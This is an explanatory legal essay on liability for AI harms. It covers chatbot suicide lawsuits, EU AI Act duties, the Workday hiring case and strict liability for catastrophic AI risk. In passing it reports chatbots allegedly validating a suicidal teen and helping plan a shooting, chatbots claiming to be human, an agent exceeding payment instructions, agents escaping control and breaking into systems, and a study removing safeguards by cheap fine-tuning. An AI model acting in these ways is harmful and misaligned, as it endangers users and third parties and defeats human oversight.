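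Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and its developer could add a safeguard that hands a conversation over to a trained person when a user repeatedly talks of suicide. All the numbers in this example are invented. The safeguard costs $0.50 per user per year and cuts the annual risk of a death caused by the chatbot from 3 in 10 million users to 1 in 10 million. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the yearly benefit per user is

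(3 − 1) / 10,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $2

The developer would spend $50 million a year to prevent 20 deaths, valued at $200 million in total. A chatbot without the safeguard would be defective on these numbers. The safeguard would still be worth its price if it prevented only one death per 20 million users.

The developer may reply that the safeguard also makes the chatbot less useful. Suppose that each year it wrongly interrupts one user in ten, such as a novelist or a grieving widow, and that each interruption causes a $20 loss. That adds $2 per user, bringing the total cost to $2.50 and making the safeguard unreasonable. If better engineering reduces wrongful interruptions to one user in 50, they cost $0.40 per user, the total falls to $0.90, and the plaintiff wins again. Juries normally weigh such factors without a formula, but the example shows why plaintiffs want the company's internal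 test results.

A developer can also object that language models do not fit this analysis. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no specific piece of programming produces a particular answer, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque these systems are. This opacity makes it hard to prove that different training would have prevented a particular reply. It is a weaker defence against claims about safeguards around the model, because a plaintiff can show by testing that a filter would have stopped a message without explaining why the model wrote it.

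### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit produced the best-known ruling on these questions. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app Character.AI, where he talked mainly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and that he had exchanged messages with one of them moments before he shot himself.

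In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including product liability and negligence.

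The judge treated Character.AI as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, but she also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its chatbots human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

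The judge also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker, relying on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app and substantially helped to integrate it. She said that merely making similar technology public would not have been enough. The ruling is therefore narrower than Goldman worried in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, which raised the concern that any company supplying a language model could become strictly liable for other companies' products.

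The court refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms. No court therefore decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

### Product or service

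In the California cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character Technologies likewise argued that its chatbot was not a tangible good. On this view, strict liability covers physical objects such as cars and water heaters, not chatbots, which give users continuing access to something closer to conversation.

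Plaintiffs reply that the company designs the software, distributes it to millions of people and profits from it, as a manufacturer does. In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI itself has called ChatGPT a product.

Courts disagreed about whether other software was a product before any of them considered chatbots. In 2022, a Florida court held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by a pedestrian who claimed that its design had distracted a driver. A California court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service. That year, a federal court handling lawsuits over social media addiction looked at each disputed feature separately rather than classifying whole platforms.

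Judge Conway's approach resembles the federal court's. Goldman objects that it rests on an illusory distinction, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection has some force for human mannerisms, since a chatbot's "uhm" is part of its messages, but less for a missing age check, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that a ruling that OpenAI provides a "service", as the company contends, would be "dispositive". Such a ruling would defeat a strict product liability claim but not a negligence claim. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A family suing over a "service" could make a similar claim, although it would have to prove carelessness.

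### Protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

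She drew on a hypothetical from Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case. Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. The same question arises when a model composes a message that nobody at the company has chosen or read.

Goldman calls the judge's position plainly wrong, since speech means stringing words together, and says she could more sensibly have asked who the speaker was. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) explains that if the output is protected, most claims, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

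Goldman's point about words is persuasive, because people read a chatbot's messages for their meaning. But a court could accept it and still allow a claim over a missing age check, since an age check would still let adults have the same conversation. Goldman answers that app design is expression and that the government cannot require age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened the argument against age checks in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. The Court did not decide whether a state could require age checks for a general chatbot.

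### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. This is why a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. The court did not discuss Section 230 in its *Garcia* ruling.

A chatbot developer can argue that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. The plaintiff can answer that the model produced a message that appears in no other source. The statute supports the plaintiff, because it counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot merely reproduced a passage from someone's website.

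Character.AI is a less obvious case because its users can create and share characters. But Garcia alleged that even these characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with the free speech argument, because a company that claims the chatbot's messages as its own speech can hardly say that someone else provided them. Goldman notes that by relying on the listeners' rights, Character Technologies avoided saying whether it was the publisher.

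### Whether the chatbot caused the death

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. Under Florida law, a defendant normally has a duty to prevent a suicide only if it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son. Judge Conway nevertheless found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty by claiming that the companies released an app with foreseeable risks they could control.

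Even if there is a duty, the family must prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v OpenAI AI product liability lawsuit*, Adam Raine's parents say he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. They allege that it became his closest confidant, validated his most harmful thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death and points to problems he already had. Calvert quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

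OpenAI could cite that number as evidence that the safeguards worked as designed and that the boy did not act on the advice. But it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, which supports the parents' argument that OpenAI could have designed the system to do more than repeat the advice.

As with the late cancer diagnosis, statistics alone will seldom prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. Even if heavy use of a chatbot raised the suicide rate by half, it would account for only a third of the suicides among heavy users. But a saved conversation can show when a teenager first mentioned suicide and how the chatbot replied, which is far more evidence than courts usually have about a person's last months.

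The causal link between the product and the injury is less direct when a user harms someone else. The *Joshi* complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University gunman's delusions, helped him plan the attack, and lacked a proper way to refer such conversations to a human. OpenAI responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the shooting, has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

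### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of cases is before the San Francisco Superior Court. On 3 February, the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits from across California as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). They include *Raine*, although Adam's father opposed coordination. In their petition for coordination, other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependency through its memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms and its tendency to agree with users.

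Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and decide common legal questions once. The February order set no trial date and paused any challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Neither order decides the merits of the claims, including whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective or whether it caused anyone's death.

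The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing OpenAI. Courthouse News reported that in April 2026 a judge ruled that a similar case in state court was not a reason to dismiss or pause the federal one. That ruling was also procedural. *Garcia* shows that such claims can survive a first challenge, but the defences based on product status, speech and Section 230 remain open.

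### Consumer protection suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. In June, Florida had filed a suit based on similar concerns.

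Consumer protection claims differ from product liability claims even when they concern the same chatbot. In a design defect case, an injured person or their family seeks compensation because the product was unsafe. In a consumer protection case, a state typically asks a court to stop misleading or unfair conduct and impose penalties, and often does not have to prove that the conduct injured a particular person. If OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as safe, a false advertising claim about its safety would fail, but a family could still argue that the design was defective. A state could win a case over a false safety claim without showing that a better design existed.

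Private plaintiffs can combine product liability and deceptive practices claims. Garcia's lawsuit included a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law, based partly on chatbots that insisted they were real people, and Judge Conway let that claim proceed.

A November 2026 lawsuit is further removed from product liability. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California law, citing incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. They seek a court order against the companies, not compensation for an injury.

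### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle for the whole country whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products, create a federal product liability claim against their developers, and let states give victims stronger protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would instead protect developers who publish certain technical information from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their system. It could therefore prevent a patient from suing the developer of an AI scan reader over a missed tumour. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

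Other proposals would displace state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The House version exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology, so ordinary product liability might have survived. Goldman was unsure whether the ban would have reduced the risk to AI companies from cases like *Garcia*.

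In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot itself abolish claims under state liability law. If Congress abolished them, it would also have to decide whether to replace them with a federal claim.

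## How responsibility is divided between developer and deployer

Most of the American chatbot lawsuits have an obvious defendant, because OpenAI and Character Technologies offer their products directly to the public. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a system and another uses it on people who didn't choose either company. The EU AI Act gives each company its own safety duties, while liability law and contracts determine who pays for a mistake.

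### The deployer's own duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers their own duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a common misconception among deployers, who read the duties on testing and documentation and conclude that compliance is "the vendor's job". Under Article 26, the employer that uses the ranking program must follow the program's instructions and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer's online form keeps only the last five jobs an applicant enters, the program may infer career gaps that don't exist, and the employer is responsible for that even if the program itself is sound.

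The European Commission's text of the article also requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, for example to rank staff for promotion. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU database but is not.

Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's rights before they first use it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore needs an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same system does not, and neither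 does a public hospital using the scan reader.

Under Article 27, the council must describe how and how often it will use the program, whom the program is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need permission to proceed. The article sets no limit on the remaining risk, so a council could record that parents will probably rank lower and use the program anyway, although discrimination law would still apply. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum and that member states may demand more of public deployers, whereas the developer's duties are the same throughout the EU.

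When an employer uses an AI program to rank job applicants, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* makes the employer, not the developer, responsible for explaining to a rejected applicant the program's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision. Telling an applicant that a two-year gap lowered their score would meet that standard, but saying only that the program gave them a low score would not. The employer can give the more specific explanation only if the developer built the program to show what lowered the score.

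According to an analysis by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right in Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar one. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. But the GDPR mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so Article 86 should help applicants whom a recruiter rejected after reading the program's ranking.

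It is not entirely clear when people can start to use the right to an explanation. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone this article. But the amendment did move the start of the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027, so an employer can argue that there is nothing to explain until then. The Act's EU-wide fines cover breaches of Article 26 but not of Articles 27 and 86, for which each member state sets its own penalties.

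### When a deployer becomes the developer

Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a deployer or anyone else takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system if they rebrand it, substantially modify it, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

| What the employer does | Its position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Changes a setting as the instructions allow | Deployer |
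| Puts its own name on the ranking program | Developer, although a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Retrains the program on its own hiring records, which nobody had planned or assessed, and changes how it treats career gaps | Developer |
| Routinely screens applicants with a chatbot whose developer has excluded hiring | Probably developer |

An employer in one of the last three rows needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original developer is no longer the developer of that system, but must help the new developer. Since the 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes adequate documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The European Union also added fines for developers that refuse to help.

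The original developer has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer that excludes hiring therefore avoids the high-risk rules and does not have to help an employer that ignores the exclusion. That employer takes on all the developer's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to meet them, so in practice it is banned from using the chatbot for hiring. The ban is sensible, since the employer could buy a program made for hiring, but a manager who pastes CVs into the chatbot is unlikely to know about it.

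The employer might reply that it only misused the chatbot, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the developer states. That defence is plausible if one manager briefly used the chatbot to screen applicants. If it also worked for a company that used the chatbot to screen every applicant, the rule on new purposes would have almost no effect.

### Building on another company's model

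Article 25 also requires the firm with the ranking program to have a written agreement with its model supplier, while protecting the supplier's trade secrets. Under a useful agreement, the supplier would give the firm advance notice of new model versions, any test results on CVs, and continued access to the old version while the firm tests its replacement. A small firm has little power to get these terms from a supplier with thousands of customers. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

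If the firm also fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on its own examples, it could become the model's developer too. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use computing power as the test, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

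Hardly any customer will reach the threshold by fine-tuning a model. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 10<sup>25</sup>. Training takes roughly six operations per model parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

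The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A company that did this would be far below the computing threshold, so the original developer would keep its duties for a model whose safeguards someone else had removed.

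### Dividing the bill

After a victim collects full compensation from one liable company, the liable companies still have to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a court awards the patient with the missed tumour €400,000. The scan reader was defective, a component from another company contributed to the harm, and the hospital carelessly ignored the list of supported scanners. If the developer's share is 50%, the component maker's 20% and the hospital's 30%, they should end up paying €200,000, €80,000 and €120,000.

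The patient can collect €400,000 from the developer without working out these shares. The developer must then recover €200,000 from the other two. If the component maker is bankrupt and cannot pay its €80,000 share, the developer bears that loss, or splits it with the hospital where national law provides for this.

Contracts can change the final division. Suppose the hospital agreed to cap what the developer could owe it at a year's fees, €50,000. If the patient collects from the hospital, the hospital recovers €50,000 from the developer and €80,000 from the component maker, and bears €270,000 of the loss instead of €120,000. A developer can also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the hospital will reimburse it for patients' claims. The developer would then bear none of the loss, no matter whom the patient sued.

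Neither clause affects the patient, because a company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the victim under the new Product Liability Directive, as ActuIA notes. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from a small company whose software it built into its product, which makes it easier for start-ups to sell to large manufacturers.

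Companies can justify liability caps and indemnities when a hospital is able to judge the risk and negotiate, because it can then pay for more protection. Often the hospital can do neither, and the clauses move the loss away from the company that could have retrained the program. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed making unfair terms in contracts for AI components unenforceable when a stronger party imposes them on a small company, but the final AI Act offers only voluntary model terms.

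### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada, the deployer, responsible for its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

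The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Because it concerned carelessness, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

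An American case tests whether a software supplier must answer for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred employers that used its hiring software had rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she held that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants.

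Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the federal employment regulator supported this theory and that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. In June 2026 Judge Lin also let claims under California law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under that law Workday is directly responsible for its own part in the hiring process, so its liability does not depend on that of its customers.

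No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that merely have an unequal effect, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, remains in the case. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse to certify further classes that could include millions of applicants. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

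Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a feature could halve applicants' chances of success, from 2% to 1%, and almost everyone in both groups would still report a rejection. The lack of scoring records is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must show that the software affected them.

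If courts uphold the theory that a developer acts as the employer's agent, an American job applicant could sue both the employer and the developer under discrimination law. In the European Union, an applicant's discrimination claim is mainly against the employer, which may know little about how the hiring program works.

### Agents with a customer's password

A private person who lets an AI agent manage their money is not a deployer under the AI Act but can still bear losses as a deployer would. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives said that customers could face liability if an agent using their login did something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The bank blocks some services that pass customers' logins to agents.

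Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an $80 electricity bill and it sends $8,000 to a stranger. American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a customer gives someone their login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Lawmakers wrote that rule for people, so the customer could argue that it does not apply to software that exceeds its instructions. The developer's terms of service may limit claims against it, and product liability rarely covers purely financial loss.

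The bank's position is reasonable where it cannot tell an agent from the customer, but the customer is least able to prevent the error. The developer can make the agent confirm large payments, and the bank can offer agents view-only access to accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta is developing a standard for agents to identify themselves and obtain the customer's permission. A record of that permission would help a court decide whether the customer, the developer or the bank made the mistake.

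### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an individual employee. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, leaving the pilots to take over in a confusing situation they had rarely practised, but public discussion focused on their errors.

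A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Uber's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

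Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, which gives some reason to think it is common. The effect is smaller in civil law, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' carelessness. For example, a radiologist who signs a report that misses a tumour is more likely to face professional discipline than to personally pay €400,000 in damages.

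The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for organising oversight, which should protect the overseer. But because Article 14 also requires an override button, a company can easily argue that its employee could have pressed it. A fair rule would hold overseers responsible only for errors that they had the information, time and authority to prevent. For example, a hospital should have to produce its staffing and training records before it blames a radiologist.

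### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only after an authority is satisfied that it can do so safely and legally without a person watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, for instance if it runs a red light.

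The user must still insure the car and take over when warned to, but the warning must give them enough time. A warning 0.2 seconds before a collision, like the one in Arizona, would not return responsibility to the user. If the user ignores a proper warning, the immunity ends. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer.

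The British system for self-driving cars is not yet in full operation. In 2025, the government planned to complete it in the second half of 2027. The system also depends on a clear handover of control between machine and person, which many AI systems lack. Either the car or the person is driving at any moment, whereas a radiologist and an AI scan reader both examine the same image. If an authority approved the AI to clear healthy patients' scans without a radiologist, the British rule would fit, and the developer would be responsible for the tumours it missed. As long as a radiologist must check every scan, some responsibility has to stay with the hospital.

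### Whether passing an assessment should bar a lawsuit

European product liability law creates no presumption in favour of a developer that has passed a safety assessment and met every safety requirement, although breaking a requirement can create a presumption against it. Most American states treat compliance as evidence that a jury may weigh, but some, including Texas, presume that a product is not defective if it meets the relevant federal standard.

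For medical devices, the US Supreme Court has made manufacturers' protection from state-law claims depend on how thoroughly the device was reviewed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker component cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route. The court let her claims proceed because, under that route, the FDA mainly checks whether a device resembles an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with premarket approval had burst during a heart procedure. The court held that federal law barred the patient's state claims, except for claims that the manufacturer had broken the federal requirements. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing a device for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours under 510(k).

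Few AI devices have premarket approval, so *Riegel* rarely protects their developers. The developer of the scan reader, which was cleared through 510(k), could generally still be sued over a missed tumour.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers much more protection with much less review. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that it covered harms such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer that had published its safety plans would have been liable for these harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could still have been liable for smaller harms caused by negligence.

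OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying its approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that a company's state of mind is not usually legally relevant when the activity is highly dangerous. Illinois later enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, instead.

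The general case for a shield has four premises:

1. A developer that passes an assessment has taken reasonable precautions.
2. Expert reviewers judge safety better than juries do.
3. The threat of unpredictable lawsuits keeps useful products off the market.
4. Fines and product bans are enough to keep developers careful.

The strength of the first premise depends on the assessment. The premise is plausible after 1,200 hours of expert review. It is much weaker for the ranking program, whose developer assesses itself, and weaker still under SB 3444, which only required a developer to publish a plan and didn't require anyone to approve it.

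The second premise is strong. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Reviewers can weigh both. But they decide before release, mostly on the developer's own evidence. A reviewer in 2028, for example, could not have tested the scan reader on a scanner that came out in 2029. A jury hears what happened after release.

Lawsuits probably discourage some useful products, as the third premise states, especially where courts disagree about the basic rules. But a full shield from liability also protects developers who make harmful choices. Suppose a developer learns after approval that a €1 million update would prevent €3 million of expected harm to patients. If the developer may have to pay for that harm, it has a reason to release the update. With a shield, it saves €1 million by waiting until a regulator finds out.

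That leaves only the regulator to act, as the fourth premise assumes. But regulators learn of only some harms, and their fines do not compensate patients.

These answers are reasons not to make compliance a complete defense, but courts could still give it some weight. They could presume that a design was reasonable if independent experts had examined the particular risk that led to the harm. The developer should lose that presumption if it withheld evidence from the reviewers or failed to act on what it learned after release. California's SB 813 takes a cautious step in this direction by letting courts consider audits as evidence.

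## Strict liability and insurance for catastrophic harm

A liability shield would reduce what a frontier developer pays after a disaster. Strict liability proposals would make the developer pay even if nobody can prove a defect or carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported in October that strict liability was winning support after AI agents had repeatedly escaped their developers' control. But liability works better for some kinds of harm than for others.

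### When liability works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety rules work better: whether companies know more about the risk than the authorities do, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A frontier developer knows its training methods, test results and safeguards far better than a regulator does, which is a reason to favour liability over regulation. But even the developer cannot fully predict or track what its models do. According to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

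AI companies' limited ability to pay for catastrophic harm is a reason for safety rules. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a pandemic. A high stock market value would not help much, since investors would sell their shares in a company that had just caused one.

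Lawsuits are also uncertain. If a terrorist group makes a pathogen with help from a model that it downloaded and ran on its own computers, investigators may never learn which model it used. Even if they do, a court would have to decide how much the model helped beyond what the group could have found elsewhere.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts get involved only after harm, whereas inspectors must also check companies that never cause any. The saving is small for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

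### A company that cannot pay

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage, the expected loss is €5 million a year. Lawyers would call a developer with assets of €2 billion "judgment-proof" because it could not pay for all of that damage. Its expected liability is only €200,000 a year, and victims and taxpayers bear the other €4.8 million.

Suppose a safeguard costing €1 million a year would halve the chance of a disaster, preventing €2.5 million of expected harm. The safeguard is worth buying, but whether the developer gains from buying it depends on how much the developer has to lose.

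| Developer's assets | Expected liability per year | Saved by the safeguard | Buys it for €1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €200,000 | €100,000 | No |
| €20 billion | €2 million | €1 million | Breaks even |
| €50 billion | €5 million | €2.5 million | Yes |

These figures assume that the victims always sue and win. If they did so only one time in three, the safeguard would save even the richest of these developers about €833,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

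Strict liability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If the safeguard cost €150,000, the developer with €2 billion would still refuse it under strict liability, because buying it would save the developer only €100,000. Under negligence law, a developer that buys the safeguard may count as careful and owe nothing. It would then save the full €200,000, so it would buy the safeguard. But this works only if courts know which safeguards a careful developer would use. Strict liability, by contrast, also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require.

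In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil discusses his proposal to let people sue over accidents that were nearly catastrophic. For example, the same model might have a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small accident, 1,000 times its chance of causing a catastrophe. If a court added €48 million to the damages for each small accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra €4.8 million a year, the amount that its limited assets let it avoid. But nobody has the data to estimate the 1,000 to 1 ratio, and a developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

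### Abnormally dangerous activities

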